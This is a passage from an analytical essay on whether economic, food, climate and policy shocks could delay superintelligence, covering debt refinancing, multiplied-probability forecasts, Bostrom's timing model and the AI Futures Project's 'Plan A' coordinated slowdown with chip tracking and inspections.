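The high end is hard to believe. The paper itself notes that no disruption in the past half century reached even 3%, and at 8% a year there would be only about a 1.5% chance of going 50 years without a 10% shortfall. The risk may have risen since then, but the lower rows seem more plausible. They also include causes unrelated to the weather, such as a new crop disease or a regional nuclear war. (The authors work on emergency foods, so they have some interest in the problem looking large.)

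A 10% shortfall would be about 300 million tonnes of grain. Current stocks could cover that for a year if the countries that hold them were willing to sell. If they weren't, prices might double, because people cut back very little on food when it gets more expensive. On the same assumptions as before, inflation in rich countries would rise by three points, interest rates by 4.5 points and the cost of a data centre by about 20%. That would delay a developer by about ten weeks. A rate rise that large could also cause a credit squeeze that stops construction for a year or more, which is the strongest argument that food shortages could seriously delay AI.

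### Tipping points and collapse

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate changes a lot and can't easily change back. For example, the Atlantic current that carries warm water north might collapse, which would make Europe colder and drier and probably weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. Halstead cites models that give a 1–5% chance of such a collapse at 4°C of warming, and thinks they probably understate the risk. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by about five metres, but over a century.

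Climate tipping points mostly unfold too slowly to delay superintelligence if it arrives as soon as the early forecasts predict. A tipping point crossed in 2035 might do most of its damage decades later. It could still matter if AI stalled for other reasons, or if scientists have misjudged how quickly these changes can happen.

A breakdown of world trade would stop production of advanced chips within months, because no country makes all the machines, chemicals and materials that go into them. Production might not resume for decades. Denkenberger and colleagues think that food losses above 30% could cause civilisation to collapse. But the main dangers that could cause losses that large are a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption that blocks sunlight, and ordinary warming is very unlikely to destroy so much food so quickly.

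Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000, but admits that many of the inputs have almost no research behind them. A collapse that humanity eventually recovered from would be more likely, and it could still delay superintelligence by a generation.

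The best reply to all these worries is that hunger reaches poor countries first, while companies build AI in rich ones. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the world could make up even a 10% food shortfall by wasting less food and using less of it for animal feed and biofuel. But prices might rise so far that the poorest people couldn't afford to eat, and they cite an estimate of 500 million deaths. People in the United States and Taiwan would pay more for food but would keep making chips.

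That is a good reason to expect only a short delay to AI. But rich countries would be safe largely because they could outbid poor ones for the same grain, and a famine would be just as terrible for the people in it even if it didn't delay any data centres.

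## Would these constraints only postpone superintelligence?

A crash or a failed harvest might cost AI developers a year or two. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive anyway, just a year or two later, is relying on four premises:

- The constraint is temporary, or it at least lets compute and methods keep improving.
- The knowledge and the hardware survive it.
- Somebody still wants to build superintelligence afterwards.
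- Nothing else stops the project in the meantime.

If all four are true, superintelligence comes late rather than never. Some are much safer assumptions than others, depending on the constraint:

| Premise | High hardware costs | Debt crisis | Climate disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is temporary | Doubtful, but progress continues | Probably, within a decade | True of a bad harvest, false of warming |
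| Knowledge and hardware survive | Yes | Knowledge yes, chips for a few years | Yes, unless world trade collapses |
| Somebody still wants to build it | If the likely profit covers the cost | Probably, though investors may stay away | Yes, at least in rich countries |
| Nothing else stops it | Weak, because the delay could be long | Fairly safe for a short crisis | Weak if the damage lasts for decades |

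### Can the price stay too high?

High costs are the constraint most likely to last. Lenders may never be so generous again, and large chip factories may always take years to build. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls even when budgets don't grow.

Three months of training on a typical one-gigawatt site costs $2.1 billion today. If superintelligence needed a training run a thousand times bigger, it would cost $2.1 trillion, which nobody could pay. If chips improve by 30% a year and methods by 50%, near the bottom of the published estimates, the same result would cost $2.6 billion ten years later. If progress were half as fast, it would cost about $75 billion, roughly what Amazon now spends on capital projects in a quarter.

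A high price can delay superintelligence for a long time without preventing it. To prevent it, chips and methods would both have to nearly stop improving, and expensive loans alone would be far from enough to cause that.

Most of the knowledge of how to build AI would survive a debt crisis, because it is in published papers and thousands of people's heads. The newest methods are more likely to be lost, because a bankrupt developer's trade secrets would remain mainly in private files and with its former staff. Rivals would probably hire those people quickly, unless the rivals were in financial trouble too.

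### Would anyone still want to build it?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth around $40 trillion a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is about 500 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in late October. As long as people believe automation would be worth that much, somebody will probably try to achieve it.

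A long slump could weaken that belief. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a scenario in which AI changes the economy more slowly than its promoters promised, and private funding for huge new training sites dries up. But the motive would disappear permanently only if companies and governments in every capable country lost interest and never regained it. Falling costs make that harder to imagine, because more people can afford to try each year.

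### What could happen in the meantime?

The longer a delay lasts, the more time there is for something else to stop the project. Suppose that governments have a 3% chance each year of signing a binding agreement not to build superintelligence. The chance that they sign one within *n* years is

1 − 0.97^*n*

That comes to a 6% chance of an agreement within two years, 14% within five, 26% within ten and 46% within twenty. If a crash moves superintelligence from five years away to seven, the chance of an agreement before it arrives rises from 14% to 19%.

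The 3% is only an illustration, and a crash could move it in either direction. Weaker AI companies would have less money for lobbying, but voters might decide that superintelligence was a fantasy and needed no treaty.

An agreement might also be temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. If an agreement had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 13 or 14 years. In that case the crash would have led to a second, longer postponement.

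### Multiplying the obstacles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, took the opposite approach. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and by "transformative" they mean, roughly, that it can do nearly all human work at no more than human cost. They listed ten things that would all have to go right by 2043, estimated the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied:

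| What has to go right by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| AI does a person's work for under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the project | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
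| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and those of avoiding the five possible derailments multiply to 38%, so the overall probability is 0.4%. The risk of a depression has little effect on this result, which would still round to 0.4% without it.

Critics objected that the steps are related. Cheap AI and mass production of chips tend to go together, so the chance of getting both is higher than the product of their separate chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their 46% estimate already assumes the earlier steps succeed and would otherwise be much lower.

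That makes the multiplication valid, but such estimates are very hard to make well. Anyone who has imagined three surprising breakthroughs in a row should probably expect the fourth much more than before. Small errors also compound over ten steps. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, and if it were 80%, their product would be 11%.

Another critic argued that the list requires too much, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would need fewer chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average, which gives about 3% instead of the correct 50%. Sanders rejected the comparison because the estimates are conditional. Conditional estimates account for related steps, but the list still excludes futures in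 which one step fails and AI succeeds anyway.

The list also includes five events that could derail the project and none that could speed it up. A race between governments, for example, might add enough funding to offset a depression. If something like that had even a 5% chance of making AGI arrive by 2043, the total probability would be more than ten times higher.

More important for the postponement argument, the forecast counts a late arrival as a failure. Sanders explained that slow learning matters more the later AGI is invented. If researchers invented it in 2038, companies would have only about four years before the deadline to train it for nearly every human task, and they might not finish until 2046. The 99.6% chance of failure combines futures like that with ones in which nobody ever builds AGI. Even if the 0.4% estimate is correct, superintelligence could still be almost inevitable.

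### How the technical steps look in late 2026

The technical steps look much easier than they did in 2023. Algorithms have improved enough that the best models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more. Kokotajlo also argues that predictions of a stall in AI progress have a terrible record, because researchers have got past each supposed barrier within a couple of years.

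AI still learns slowly. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers because they needed so much real-world practice. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but developing them took years of driving and billions of dollars. Kokotajlo considers AI's need for so much data the most plausible remaining barrier to progress. He thinks this need matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data.

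The 16% chance for running costs now looks too low. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of coding agents each day, which at $25 an hour would amount to four agents working around the clock. Those agents still do only part of a researcher's job, so this isn't yet the price of a whole worker. Chip production is also growing quickly.

Robots matter for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, but superintelligence only has to outperform people at intellectual work. If we drop the robot step and give the other four technical steps illustrative chances of 95%, 80%, 70% and 80%, the combined chance is 43%, or 16% after including the original derailments. As the technical steps get easier, more of the remaining doubt comes from the derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried much more about war and regulation than about a depression.

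### When food prices and debt go wrong together

A food shock or a fall in AI revenue might do little damage alone but a lot if they coincided. Suppose a data centre's owner has to refinance $30 billion of debt and repay it in equal instalments over five years. At 7% interest, the payments are $7.3 billion a year. The site earns $9 billion a year after running costs.

A harvest bad enough to double food prices might raise interest rates by 4.5 percentage points, which would increase the payments to $8.2 billion. Disappointing demand for AI might cut the site's earnings by 10%, to $8.1 billion:

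| | Earnings as expected | Earnings 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Refinanced at 7% | $1.7 billion to spare | $0.8 billion to spare |
| Refinanced at 11.5% | $0.8 billion to spare | $0.1 billion short |

The owner can survive either shock but not both. A lender who expected both would probably refuse to refinance the debt, and the owner could then default even though the site was still earning $8.1 billion a year.

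The two shocks are also more likely to coincide than if they were independent, because families and businesses that pay more for food and energy have less to spend on AI. El Niño's worst effects on food and the hyperscalers' greatest need for outside money could also happen to fall in the same year, 2027.

Linked risks change the odds in two ways. Suppose a food shock and a credit squeeze each have a 20% chance of happening in the next five years:

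| | If they are unrelated | If they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 64% | 72% |
| Only one happens | 32% | 16% |
| Both happen | 4% | 12% |

Each shock still has a 20% chance in the right-hand column, but the two now tend to occur together. This triples the chance of the worst case, in which both occur. It also raises the chance that neither occurs, because the shocks are concentrated in fewer of the possible futures.

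If each shock caused a one-year delay and the two together caused a two-year delay, the average delay would be 0.4 years in both columns. But if they made each other worse and together caused a five-year delay, the average would be 0.5 years for unrelated shocks and nearly 0.8 for linked ones. Someone who estimates each delay separately and adds them up will therefore underestimate the chance of a very long delay and the chance of no delay.

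### What is a delay worth?

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. About 62 million people die every year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people already alive count. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it, even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

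Waiting can still be better than launching immediately. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting another year is worth it if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than roughly 2.5% of its current value. If a year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 45%, the chance of a good outcome rises by 10% and waiting is clearly worth it. If the risk falls only to 49%, that chance rises by just 2% and it isn't.

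In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast.

The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who also cares about future generations might accept a much longer delay in return for a small cut in the risk of extinction. Bostrom's model implies that older people should be in more of a hurry than younger ones. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in the present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65.

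How developers use the delay may matter more than its length. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leading country pauses for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety work, the risk falls to 29%. If it uses them to serve customers instead, the risk is still 71%. Those figures assume that the race is very dangerous and that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If the second country's project remains dangerous, the risk is 94% or 96%, so the pause achieves little either way.

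### A deliberate delay to 2040

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 essay, *AI 2040*, calls for a deliberate delay. It presents its "Plan A" scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The two governments first find the chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and the governments can trace the rest through a few companies' sales records. The planners think this would locate 98.5% of the chips, Astral Codex Ten reports. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies keep training better models, but only up to a limit that both governments raise together. The companies also publish everything about their research except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), Kokotajlo told Axios.

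In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on making superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that people could do this alone in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

The planners don't want to wait much longer than 2040, because treaties break down and a country might use hidden chips to build dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better chips and methods could eventually let a small laboratory do the same. A longer wait also leaves more time for other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. An accidental delay of several decades would have many of the same drawbacks.

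The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have criticised the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, Semafor reports.

### The danger of waiting with more chips

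Plan A slows software but lets compute keep growing, so a broken agreement could lead to a much faster race than the one it had prevented. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times faster. With Gan's square root, it would be about three times faster:

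| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | A one-year explosion now takes | With Gan's square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Growing compute also makes cheating more tempting. In the main example in Gan's paper, a country that secretly resumed work at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after both sides had respected the pause for two years, it would need less than six months. That leaves the two countries less time to detect cheating, and monitoring eventually costs them more than cooperation is worth. In the example, this happens after 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods are shorter than Plan A's five-year pause. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable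 than the exact timing.

The AI Futures Project proposes making the extra compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with the destruction, because both countries would lose most of their new industry and a country that cheated might keep its lead.

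Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of hardware first and letting software improve slowly. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter favours something similar and thinks heavily restricting the supply of compute could delay superintelligence by 15–30 years in many scenarios. Another commenter warns that researchers might discover a method that needs very little hardware, in which case limits on data centres would achieve much less.

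### How a crash differs from a plan

A lasting shortage of money would also hold back hardware while software kept improving. It might be safer than Plan A in one respect, because the world would have fewer chips when the race resumed. But if chip factories kept running while AI companies went bankrupt, there would be plenty of cheap, spare chips and no inspectors to track them.

Safety research would probably suffer. A developer short of cash would use its chips to serve paying customers, as in the worse of Gan's two pauses. Some charitable funding for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI shares, so that funding would shrink in the same crash. Politicians might also stop listening to researchers whose warnings seemed to have been wrong.

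The recovery could then be unusually fast. Suppose compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods make each unit of it 2.5 times as effective, so that effective compute grows about sixfold a year. A crash stops compute growth for two years while methods keep improving at the same rate. If chipmakers have kept expanding and developers return to the old trend within a year, their compute rises almost 16-fold in that year and their effective compute 39-fold.

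In that extreme case, two normal years of progress would happen in one. Safety researchers would have half the usual time to test each new generation of models, perhaps with fewer staff than before the crash. Under Plan A, governments could limit how quickly progress resumed, but after a crash, developers that had fallen behind would have strong reasons to hurry.
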